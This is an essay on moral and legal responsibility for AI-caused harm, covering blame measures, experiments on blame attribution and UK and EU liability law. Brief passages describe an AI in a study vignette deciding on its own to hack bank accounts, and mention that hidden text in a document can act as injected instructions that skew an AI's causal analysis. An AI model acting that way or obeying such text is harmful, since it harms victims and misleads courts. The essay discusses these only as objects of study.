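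The definition uses the probabilities the agent actually had in mind, which is a weakness. An officer who has never considered that a credit record might be wrong will not meet the epistemic condition, even if it was careless not to consider it. Beckers starts from the idea that the agent *should* have been able to foresee the outcome, but the formal definition has no standard for what people should believe.

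### The loan officer's degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame can include a standard for what an agent should have foreseen. It is the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. To apply the standard, an investigator can replace the agent's own probabilities with the ones they should have had.

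Let the harm be the refusal of a creditworthy applicant, meaning one who would have repaid the loan. The officer sees that the system has marked the applicant for refusal and thinks there is a 5% chance that she is creditworthy. If she is, the officer's degree of responsibility for the harm is 1, because an override would have prevented it. If she isn't, there is no harm and the degree is 0. The degree of blame for letting the refusal stand is therefore

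0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives the same answer. It is the probability of the harm given what the agent did, here 0.05, minus the probability given the alternative, here 0.

Now suppose the officer sees an explanation before deciding. It lists the records behind each input and shows that the applicant disputes one of the two missed payments. The officer then thinks there is a 60% chance that the applicant is creditworthy. If the officer still lets the refusal stand, the officer's degree of blame is 0.6.

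If the same explanation arrives a month after the refusal, everyone learns that the bureau's error contributed to the score. But the officer's degree of blame is still 0.05, because the officer had only the earlier information when deciding. An investigator who has read the explanation has to be careful not to forget that the officer hadn't seen it.

These figures don't account for the bad loans that would result from overriding refusals. If an officer overrode every refusal that had a 5% chance of being wrong, then for each approved applicant who would repay, there would be 19 who would not. So a low degree of blame seems right in the first case, but the officer has much less of an excuse in the second.

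### Explanations for the person who decides

If an explanation can change the officer's blame only when it arrives in time, perhaps organisations should make sure it does. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues for this using an invented hiring case. Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects April, a Black woman, because a system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but a trustworthy body has accredited it, and Herbert has good reason to think it fair.

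Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so Baum and colleagues hold him responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination. An explanation could change that even if it never mentioned race. If it showed that the system gave a lot of weight to April's university and postcode, Herbert might notice that the university was historically Black and check how the system had rated similar candidates.

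They also consider what happens when Herbert disagrees with the system. He ranks April among the top three candidates, but the system does not. The system might be biased, or it might have found that people with her qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so any choice he makes is arbitrary. Since the system's recommendation makes no difference when they agree, it is useful mainly when they disagree, which is when he most needs to know the reasons for its recommendation.

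This is a good argument for giving Herbert the explanation before he decides, but it overstates his innocence when he doesn't have one. Baum and colleagues concede that he can sometimes rely on the system's track record or his own. He also knows that systems like this can have hidden biases, so his degree of blame, like the officer's 0.05, is low but not zero.

The proposal can also be unfair to the person who receives the explanation. An officer with two minutes per file and no real freedom to override the system gains little control from the explanation, but is now on record as having ignored a warning. The officer could then bear alone the responsibility that others should share, an outcome Porter and colleagues objected to in the Uber case.

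Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that the point of requiring explanations is to preserve meaningful human control, which on this account means that a person can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the output. But Robbins rejects a general requirement that AI be explainable, because a person can use an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. A loan officer, for example, should reject "the applicant is short" as a reason and accept "the applicant has a low debt-to-savings ratio". Robbins argues that a lender that knows the acceptable considerations could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. The paper concludes that opaque models should not make decisions that require an explanation, such as refusing a loan.

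The argument overlooks the difference between knowing which considerations are acceptable and knowing how much each should count. A lender may know that income and missed payments are relevant and still need data to decide how much weight to give each. Checking the considerations would not catch the bureau's error, because "two missed payments" is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan.

### Responsibility for choosing to use the system

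Matthias looks for someone responsible for the particular output, but one could look instead at the earlier decision to use the system. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) review several replies to Matthias that keep responsibility with people. Some philosophers regard even the most complicated algorithm as a tool whose behaviour reflects the decisions of its designers and users. Others propose that a sufficiently senior person could agree to take responsibility for what a machine does, and some makers of self-driving cars have promised to do this for accidents.

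Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a military commander who uses an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. The commander can be to blame even if nobody ever explains why the system did it, because the commander knew it was unpredictable and used it anyway.

The same reasoning applies to the lender's managers. If each refusal has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal in 100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is over 99%. The managers can therefore be almost certain that someone will be wrongly refused, even though they can't know who. Matthias dismissed this kind of statistical knowledge, but it is enough to require the managers to justify using the system.

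They may be able to justify it, because any method of choosing borrowers will refuse some who would have repaid. Baum and colleagues point out that even the least biased system anyone could build could still treat a few people unfairly. Its developers and deployers would then have done nothing wrong. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept this result. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. For AI, Simpson and Müller would require the risk to be as low as technologically feasible, both overall and for each person.

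Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care with AI, and that a reasonable-care standard would in practice let engineers decide. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying only on what doctors consider reasonable. This is a good objection to letting engineers set the standard, but it doesn't show that someone must be to blame when everybody has met a demanding standard.

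Baum and colleagues think April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, should have someone to blame, because people set up and used the system that harmed her. This is easy to sympathise with, but her need for someone to blame cannot make a careful person blameworthy. Baum and colleagues allow that compensation might sometimes be an acceptable substitute for blame.

The choice to deploy a system closes much of Matthias's responsibility gap, but not all of it. The gap remains for harms that happen even though everyone took proper care. Finding the cause of such a harm afterwards does not make it anyone's fault.

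### Four gaps instead of one

Blame is only one of the things people want when something goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "the" responsibility gap is really at least four, and an explanation that arrives after the harm helps with some much more than others:

| Gap | What is missing | What a later explanation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Show what people could have known, but not give them that knowledge in time |
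| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their decision to those it affects | Supply much of the answer, as when a doctor has to explain a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can justify a decision to the public | Help, if officials can get it and are willing to release it |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Help to prevent the next harm |

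Public accountability can fail even when an explanation exists. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite cases from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* in which private contractors could not or would not say why the welfare systems they ran for US states had gone wrong.

They conclude that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing the gaps. It isn't sufficient partly because only a few experts with plenty of time may be able to understand a very complex system, and only after the event. It isn't always necessary because people can be culpable for using a system they knew nobody understood. They propose designing the whole arrangement, including the people, so that for every relevant action at least one person understands the system's abilities and limits and knows that others may hold them responsible for that action. This would remove many excuses in advance, provided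 the person also has the power to intervene.

If the lender investigates, tells the applicant about the false entry and explains why its managers chose 650, she has the answers she was owed, even if the officer was not to blame.

### Staying ignorant and the duty to find out

If reading an explanation can raise an officer's degree of blame from 0.05 to 0.6, officers have a reason not to read it. Suppose the system marks 1,200 applicants for refusal, of whom 60 are creditworthy. The explanations show a disputed entry in 100 of the files, and all 60 creditworthy applicants are among those 100. Compare three officers who each handle all these files:

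- The first never opens the explanations and lets every refusal stand. This harms 60 people, with a degree of blame of 0.05 for each.
- The second reads all the explanations and still lets every refusal stand. This harms the same 60 people, with a degree of blame of 0.6 for each.
- The third reads them and overrides the 100 refusals with disputed entries. This harms none of the 60, but the lender also approves 40 people who will not repay.

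The two officers do the same amount of harm, but the first gets a twelfth of the blame. A lender could exploit this by never buying the explanation software, and a developer by not running tests that might reveal a problem.

But people can have a duty to find out. Baum and colleagues describe a kind of indirect responsibility in which someone is to blame for a harm because they are to blame for the ignorance that led to it, for example by not doing enough to stay informed. The calculation then uses the probability the officer should have had. If reading the explanation was part of the job, the first officer's degree of blame for refusing the applicants with disputed entries is also 0.6.

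This answers the objection only if the duty is reasonable. Nobody can check everything, and an officer who had no reason to doubt an accredited system may have had no duty to investigate it. The duty may also belong to someone else. Baum and colleagues suggest that if Herbert doesn't know enough about biased models to recognise a suspicious explanation, whoever should have made sure he was competent may be responsible instead. Similarly, if the lender's managers gave officers too little time to read the explanations, the managers should get most of the blame.

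An investigation after the harm can show what a proper check would have found. If the applicant's dispute was already on file when the officer let the refusal stand, reading the file would have raised the officer's estimate to 60%, and that is the right figure to use if the officer had a duty to read it. If she disputed the entry only after the refusal, even reading everything would have given the officer no warning, so the figure stays at 5%. The false entry contributed to her score in the same way in both cases, so to assess the officer's blame, an investigator needs to know when information became available as well as what caused the output.

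The findings also change what people can be expected to know next time. AISI may have had a good excuse for not explicitly telling the model to leave outsiders alone. Now that it has published what happened, anyone who runs a similar test without that instruction will have a much weaker excuse.

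## Do explanations change whom people blame?

An investigator can work out how much blame the loan officer deserves by finding out what the officer could have known, and when. Customers, journalists and jurors rarely do this, and instead decide who was at fault based on what they hear happened. Hearing why the AI system produced its output may change their minds.

Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations could change how people assign blame for the worse. On one philosophical account, blaming people means responding to the reasons they acted on. A system that explains its decisions after the event seems to have reasons, so people may start to treat it as something they can blame. They may also think it is more capable than a system that explains nothing, and people generally blame an agent more if they believe it could have prevented the harm.

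The argument also applies to the person the decision affects. Our applicant may be told that she would have got the loan with an income of 65 thousand. This makes the refusal look like something she could have avoided, although she had no say in the formula and may have no way of earning more. Lima and colleagues therefore warned that explanations could shift blame from developers to the machine and to the people it makes decisions about. They added that developers could encourage this shift deliberately, because developers decide what the explanations contain.

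### A rejected applicant and an emergency patient

Three of the four researchers, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, then tested the part about the machine in experiments with 1,153 people in the United States, reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). In the first experiment, 209 participants read about Taylor, who applies for a job as a junior software developer. The company uses an AI system to choose new employees, and the system rejects her. One group read no explanation, a second read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and a third read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI system, its developer and the company deserved.

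In the second experiment, 406 people read about a hospital that used an AI system to assess emergency patients. Taylor arrived with common symptoms of a heart attack, and the system classified her as non-critical. The explanation, if there was one, was either that she had no pre-existing conditions or that she was a woman. After eight hours, either a doctor examined her and prescribed medication, or she had a heart attack and died.

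The third experiment, with 538 people, added versions in which Taylor was African American or had symptoms of kidney failure. Doctors have sometimes considered race in decisions about kidney disease, so a hospital might really give the discriminatory explanation used here.

The table shows how much of the variation in blame ratings came from the explanation people read and how much came from whether Taylor died. The percentages are partial eta squared values, which exclude variation due to the other factors. About 2% is a small effect, and 6% is a medium one.

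| Who got the blame | Hiring: explanation | Second experiment: explanation | Second experiment: death | Third experiment: explanation | Third experiment: death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Developer | 17% | 6% | 2% | 7% | 3% |
| Deployer | 8% | 2% | 7% | 1% | 8% |

Nearly all of the effect in the explanation columns came from the discriminatory explanations, which raised blame of the developer and, less strongly, of the deployer. When Lima and colleagues pooled the three experiments, an ordinary explanation made no difference to how much people blamed any party, compared with no explanation.

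Participants noticed the explanations, since they rated the systems that explained themselves as better at explaining their decisions. About 770 people read either an ordinary explanation or none, which was probably enough to detect a difference in blame of a fifth of a standard deviation. If ordinary explanations of this kind do affect blame, the effect is probably small.

This counts against both the prediction about machines and the hope that explanations will lead people to the humans responsible. The result makes sense given what readers can learn from each explanation. Taylor's lack of experience is a fact about Taylor, and readers can't learn from it how the developer or the company behaved. But a rejection "because she is a woman" is evidence that somebody built a sexist system and somebody else used it.

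A company that has discriminated therefore has good reason to prefer an ordinary explanation. Bob, the hypothetical lender, would probably have avoided a good deal of blame by telling Alice about her income and years of work but leaving out her sex.

Taylor's death mainly made people blame the hospital more. Lima and colleagues suggest that people judge each party by what it controls. Developers control how the system makes and explains its decisions, while deployers control how they use it and so how much harm it can do.

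How much participants blamed the AI system depended mostly on whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all. Lima and colleagues sorted the reasons that 993 participants gave for their ratings. People who pointed to the machine's own role blamed it about 1.8 points more than others did, and people who rejected the idea of blaming software blamed it about 1.4 points less. This is less informative than it looks, because "the system is to blame" counted as a reason, and anyone who writes that will also give a high rating. But the people who pointed to the machine also blamed the developer 0.3 points more, the opposite of what one would expect if blaming the machine reduced blame of developers.

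The experiments did not test the prediction about affected people, because nobody rated how much blame Taylor deserved. The explanations also gave only a reason for the decision. None described what Taylor could have changed to get a different result, the kind of explanation most likely to make her seem to have been in control.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) offers a little evidence about the reverse situation, in which people cannot see a system's reasons. Participants judged examples of manipulative chatbot design. When the chatbot's reasoning was opaque, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. When the chatbot simulated authority, 22 held the company responsible and 8 the model. So people can blame a machine that doesn't state its reasons, though the numbers are small and the examples also differed in other ways.

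### Who chose to hack the bank?

Even if the presence of an explanation matters little, people may still respond to what they learn from it about who did what. Psychologists have found that when people pick out a cause from a chain of events, they tend to favour events close to the outcome, though much less so when only the person who acted earlier broke a rule. They also tend to favour actions that somebody intended or could have foreseen.

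*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people choose a cause when one link in the causal chain is an AI system. In the basic version of the story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack into bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

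British and American participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the result. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution. In the first study, 50 people gave the AI a causal rating of 80 and Brown 42. Later studies varied the story:

| Version of the story | Brown | AI | Developer |
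|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack | 82 | 62 | |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | |
| Brown orders the hack; the developer knew the AI could help attack banks | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| The AI chooses to hack; the developer did too little testing | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Brown orders the hack; the AI has two parts | 89 | 52 and 57 | |
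| The AI chooses to hack; the AI has two parts | 25 | 69 and 78 | |

How much of a cause people considered Brown depended mainly on whether he had chosen the hacking. When he ordered it, people considered him more of a cause than the AI, even though the AI carried it out. When the AI chose the hacking, they considered the AI more of a cause. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. Blame followed the same pattern.

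The third study swapped the roles. An AI told Brown to generate money, and he decided to hack the bank. People gave him a causal rating of 93 for this, compared with 80 for an AI that had done the same thing. They gave the AI 27 for the vague instruction, whereas Brown had received 51 when he gave it. When the AI explicitly ordered the hack and Brown carried it out, they gave Brown 84 and the AI 56. So when both intended the harm, people rated the human as more of a cause, whether he gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an order and an AI system as much less free.

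Studies of other situations have mixed results. In those Carro and Lagnado review, people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, blamed humans and AI about equally in health care, and blamed a farm robot less than a person or a company that made the same decision. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, asked 321 people about decisions that a human and an AI had shared. According to Carro and Lagnado, they tended to attribute more of the responsibility to the AI.

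People in these studies also judged causes quite differently from how a but-for test would. When Brown ordered the hack in the second study, participants thought the losses were about equally unlikely without him and without the AI, but they rated him 20 points higher as a cause. The mismatch was larger in the fourth study, where participants rated the likelihood of the losses at 59 without Brown, 29 without the developer and 24 without the AI. A but-for test would rank Brown as the weakest cause, but participants rated him the strongest. Anyone who reports a calculated causal contribution to the public should expect some readers to take it as a claim about intention or wrongdoing.

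The developer's rating was about 80 whether it had ignored a warning from its own tests or had failed to test properly. This was as high as the rating of the AI that did the hacking. Carro and Lagnado say the result runs counter to the responsibility gap. It does suggest that ordinary people will hold a company responsible as well as the machine. But Matthias claimed that sometimes nobody *deserves* to be held responsible, and he was thinking of makers who could not have predicted the harm. The developer was careless in both versions of this story, so a story with a careful developer would be a better test of whether people see a gap.

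### One AI system or two components

The fifth study kept the actions the same and changed how the story described the AI. Participants read that AI agents typically have two components: a language model that interprets the request and works out the steps, and a tool that carries them out. The story then described what each component did during the hack.

When Brown had only asked for money, his causal rating was 25, compared with 51 in the second study, and his blame rating was 28, compared with 50. When he had ordered the hack, his ratings did not fall. The description seems to have lowered his ratings only when he had not chosen the harm.

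Carro and Lagnado think people spread causal responsibility over the components and leave less for the user. The task did not require this, since participants rated each party separately and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. The AI itself lost little responsibility. Carro and Lagnado report a fall from 80 to 69, but 69 is the rating for the language model alone, and participants rated the tool 78.

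A purely causal measure would not produce this pattern. If the hack would not have happened without Brown's request, his degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's definition is 1, however many steps come between the request and the theft. These participants rated the losses as somewhat less likely without Brown than the earlier participants had (31 compared with 41). So they treated his request as more necessary, if anything, while rating him as less of a cause.

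The size of the effect is uncertain because the two figures come from separate studies. Participants in the fifth study were about eight years older on average. The second study's story also mentioned that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, while the fifth's did not. The first study's story left out the campaign too, and Brown's causal rating in that study was 42. The fairer comparison is therefore between 42 and 25, a fall of 17 points (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 28), which is still a large effect for a change in description.

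The same correction matters more for the developer's effect on Brown's rating. His rating fell to 38 when the story included a developer that had done too little testing. That is well below 51 but close to 42, so adding the developer may have had little effect on his rating.

Technical investigators almost always have to describe a system's components. Audita's reports, for example, trace an accident through the messages of individual agents. If the fifth study's result holds up, readers of such a report may underestimate the role of whoever set the agents to work, even if the report is accurate. Investigators could guard against this by stating the user's or deployer's decision as prominently as the technical steps that followed it.

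### Where jurors put the machine's share

A court cannot find an AI system liable, so jurors who blame one have to decide what to do with its share of the fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 people in the United States served as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases in which somebody lost $100,000.

In one case, an author emails an unpublished novel to some friends. One friend, an editor, uploads it to an AI system for feedback. The company behind the system trains it on users' files unless they opt out, and the system later reproduces long excerpts for strangers, who post them online. The author's publisher then cancels the book deal. Jurors divided 100% of the fault among the author, the company, the friend and the AI system.

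Among the jurors who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had started with identical figures in the novel case went in different directions:

| | Author | Company | Friend | AI system |
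|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, second time | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Second juror, second time | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Third juror, second time | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second kept the other parties' shares in the same proportions as before. The third raised the author's and the friend's shares and reduced the company's.

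How often jurors moved fault to the wrong place depends on where one thinks it should go. One view is that a company should answer for all of its system's fault, as employers do for their employees. By that standard, the second and third jurors both wrongly shifted some of it onto other people, as did jurors in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). Another view is that keeping the old proportions is neutral. By that standard, only the third juror misplaced fault, and the same happened in 26 of 95 judgements (27%).

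The lower figure is better evidence that people judge victims and users in particular more harshly, because a juror who only keeps the old proportions has not changed their opinion of anyone. But the higher figure matters to victims, who in many places receive less compensation as their share of the fault rises. The victim's share rose in 40 of the 71 judgements.

Even the lower figure may overstate the effect of removing the AI. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without being told that the AI could not bear any, so some of the shifts may be ordinary changes of mind. All the jurors had at least a bachelor's degree, and each decided alone after reading a one-paragraph story. In a real trial, the author's lawyer would surely argue that the company should be held responsible for its system, and the other jurors might agree.

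Jurors in the experiment who thought that the AI systems they use every day can plan or feel were hardly more likely to assign fault to the AI in the stories. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, small enough to be due to chance. This is some evidence against the 2022 argument's assumption that people blame a machine because it looks like an agent with reasons, though the jurors might have answered differently if asked about the systems in the stories.

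Jurors also paid attention to what each party should and could have done. They answered whether the author, the company and the friend had each contributed to the harm, been obliged to prevent it and been able to prevent it. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of parties who had both contributed unintentionally. The party with more of the other two features, obligation and ability, received at least as much fault in 84% of the comparisons, compared with 58% when the shares of fault were shuffled at random. Explanations based on a model's inputs usually leave out obligations and abilities, which may be one reason ordinary explanations have so little effect on blame.

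### Trying real explanations

Lima and colleagues wrote their own explanations in plain sentences so that everybody would understand them. Carro and Lagnado changed the events or the description of the AI, and Nguyen and colleagues did not vary explanations at all. None of them showed participants output from a real explanation method, such as a chart of Shapley values or an attribution graph. Real explanations can be confusing, and two methods can contradict each other. The participants also had no reason to suspect that anyone had chosen an explanation to protect themselves.

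In an experiment closer to real use, participants used an AI app to decide whether mushrooms in pictures were edible or poisonous, then read an invented story in which the app's mistake led to a poisoning. They blamed the AI less when explanation techniques had made the app more transparent. Lima and colleagues also cite an early study in which people blamed users less if a machine explained its mistake. These results aren't fully consistent, and they may depend on whether people have used the system themselves or only read about it.

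A more useful experiment could use the loan case to compare an explanation of the model with an account that includes the people around it. One group would learn only that the lender refused the applicant. A second would also learn that two recorded missed payments lowered her score by 80 points. A third would learn all of this, plus the credit bureau's error, the raised threshold and the officer's power to override the decision. Each group would then rate how much blame each party deserves, including the applicant.

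Existing results suggest that the second group would blame the lender and the software company about as much as the first would, and that the third would blame the bureau and the lender's managers more. They provide much less evidence about whether the second group would blame the applicant for a payment she never missed.

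## How does the law turn a causal explanation into liability?

The refused loan applicant could lose in court even if everyone accepted a complete explanation of what happened. English courts seldom award compensation for negligence to someone who has lost only money, so her claim might fail before a judge considered the explanation. Lending rules, such as the duty to give reasons for refusing credit, may help her more.

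The law of negligence has more to offer someone with a physical injury. In another invented case, a driverless truck in a warehouse hits a worker who steps out three metres in front of it, and breaks his leg. A truck in good order, driving at the recommended speed, would have stopped within 1 metre. Three faults each added 1.5 metres to that distance:

- The developer's software was slow to recognise the worker, because of his reflective jacket.
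- His employer had set the truck to drive faster than the developer recommended.
- A maintenance contractor had left worn brakes on the truck.

The truck therefore needed 5.5 metres to stop. If any one fault had been absent, it would have needed 4 metres and still hit him. If any two had been absent, it would have needed 2.5 metres and stopped in time. For simplicity, we assume that any collision would have broken his leg.

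### A negligence claim, step by step

Few claims about harm from AI have reached the English courts, so lawyers are working out how the ordinary rules apply. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges, lawyers and industry experts, published a legal statement on the subject in July 2026. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues), covers harm that nobody intended. It doesn't bind courts, but judges are likely to consult it.

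The worker has to get through five steps, and an explanation of the truck's behaviour helps much more with some than with others:

| Step | What he has to show | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant had to take care to avoid this kind of harm | Very little |
| Breach | The defendant took less care than was reasonable | What a sensible test would have looked for |
| Factual cause | The breach contributed to the injury | Often the main evidence |
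| Legal cause | The link between breach and injury is close enough for liability | Whether the failure was of a foreseeable kind |
| Damage | He suffered a loss that the law compensates | Very little |

Duty depends mostly on the relationship between the parties. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) summarises the statement for injury lawyers. In one example, the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. A company that builds a general-purpose model may owe a duty if both the use and the harm were foreseeable. In *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian case about this kind of duty, the claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to a user's suicide and that OpenAI should have protected vulnerable users. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT advised him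 over a hundred times to contact crisis services.

The worker's employer is in a weaker position than the developer, because it must provide a safe system of work and cannot pass that duty to anyone else. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm the organisation had to prevent, even if it was not negligent in using AI. The worker might therefore win against his employer without explaining the recognition software. He could not argue that the employer is liable for the truck as it would be for a careless employee, because liability of that kind requires a wrong by another legal person.

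The employer could then try to recover some of the money. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* discusses a hospital trust that is liable for a defective diagnostic tool and seeks a contribution from the developer. A detailed causal explanation may matter more in that dispute than in the patient's claim.

To show that the developer breached its duty, the worker can use the explanation to identify precautions to ask about. If reflective jackets delay recognition, the worker can ask whether the developer tested the truck on people wearing them. Warehouse workers wear these jackets all the time, so a careful developer surely would have. But if the delay occurred only with a rare combination of jacket, lamp and floor colour, the claim might fail. Mandagere reports that a negligence claim may not succeed where a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. As with the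 loan officer's blame, a discovery made after the accident doesn't show what the developer should have known before it.

For systems that learned their behaviour, courts are likely to focus on the training data and on how the developer tested the outputs, according to the statement. A court can also ask whether a deployer took reasonable steps to choose a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all.

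### When the but-for test fails or the records are missing

An explanation matters most at the factual cause step. But here that step seems to clear everyone, because none of the three faults is a but-for cause, just as neither the bureau's error nor the raised threshold was one in the loan case.

English law has an exception for this. According to Mishcon de Reya, where several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself, it may be enough that a party "materially contributed to the damage". Courts have applied the exception to industrial disease and medical negligence, and the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it more generally. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not use it for AI. The truck case fits the description. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each fault has a degree of responsibility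 of 1/2, which can be enough under this exception.

The worker may also lack evidence. Mandagere separates two reasons for this, which call for different remedies. The first is that nobody kept the records. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*, a seaman claimed that noise had damaged his hearing, but his employer had never measured the noise. The Court of Appeal held that judges should assess a claimant's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, when the defendant's own breach made the facts hard to prove. Courts could treat a developer the same way if it should have logged the truck's camera images but didn't.

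The other reason is that the scientific evidence cannot show what caused the harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, workers had breathed in asbestos while working for several employers, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused their cancer. The House of Lords accepted that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. The statement suggests that the "black box" nature of AI might also lead courts to approach causation differently.

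Relying on *Fairchild* would be premature for most AI systems, though, because someone can often rerun the model to test what caused the harm, which is impossible with a cancer. The drafters point out that experts can fill some gaps in the evidence by experiment. In the truck case, an engineer could replay the camera images with the jacket altered and measure how much sooner the software recognises the worker.

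To dispute legal cause, the developer might argue that the truck's own decision came between the developer's carelessness and the injury. The drafters compare an autonomous system with a child, whose acts usually don't break the chain of causation even when deliberate. Pinsent Masons quotes their view that a developer or deployer is very likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". As with moral blame, it is enough that the developer could have foreseen the risk that slow recognition would injure someone.

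An explanation can also count against the injured person. Courts reduce compensation when claimants have carelessly contributed to their own harm. In the statement's example, someone follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing that it has serious hazards another route would avoid. If the system had explained the hazards before they set off, that explanation would be good evidence of what they knew.

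### Getting an explanation admitted as evidence

A court has to decide whether to accept an explanation before it can decide what the explanation proves. English rules on expert evidence are written for human experts, who owe a duty to the court and can answer questions. An AI system's analysis of what caused an accident resembles an expert's opinion, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) asks who the expert would be in that case. The firm also warns that someone can hide invisible text in a document, which an AI system will read as instructions. One side could use this to skew a causal analysis that still looked neutral.

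According to Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony*, a proposed US rule, Rule 707, would hold evidence known to come from AI to the same standards as expert testimony. In federal courts, such testimony must be based on enough facts or data and on a reliable method that has been reliably applied.

A chart of Shapley values might not easily meet such a test. The party that offers it has to show that the method is reliable for the question in dispute, and a cryptographic proof like ExpProof's can't show that. The other side can also produce LIME results that contradict the chart. A replay of the truck's camera images should be easier to defend, because the other side's engineer can repeat it and both engineers can answer questions in court.

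### When a defect replaces fault

Under strict product liability, an injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to show that anyone was careless, so there is no need to argue about what the developer should have known, but they still have to prove causation.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict liability to software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and a correction in May 2026 changed this to include products that went on sale that day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but an update or continued learning that substantially changes a product can make it count as a new one.

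Under European Union law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The recitals, which explain the purpose of each rule, add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. So a developer could not defend itself just by showing that nobody could have predicted the particular failure, as Matthias did for the lift.

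Under a narrower defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the manufacturer itself knew. Better explanation methods therefore make the defence harder to use. If researchers had published a method that would have revealed the problem with reflective jackets, a developer that had never heard of it would still be liable. Member states may also keep or introduce rules that remove the defence, within limits.

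It's less clear how to decide whether a learning system is defective. *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents Mindy Duffourc's argument that the usual test suits products with fixed properties, while AI products have "behavior". The law has standards for how people should behave but none for how products should. For example, is a truck defective if it recognises workers faster than a human driver on average, but more slowly when they wear reflective jackets? An explanation can identify the weakness, but a court still has to decide how much safety the public can expect. Under the directive, it can't find a product defective solely because a better one exists.

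### How a claimant can win without a full explanation

The developer usually has the model, the test results and the logs, while the injured worker has a broken leg. Articles 9 and 10 of the directive deal with this imbalance. If his accident had happened in an EU country under the new rules, his claim would go roughly like this:

1. He presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible.
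2. At his request, the court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them.
3. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the truck was defective.
4. If he establishes a defect, and his injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
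5. If he still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume what he can't prove, provided he shows that it is likely.
6. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The worker can establish the presumption of defect in two other ways. First, the worker can show that the truck did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. According to the recitals, this includes lacking a legally required means of recording its operation. Second, the worker can show that the truck obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

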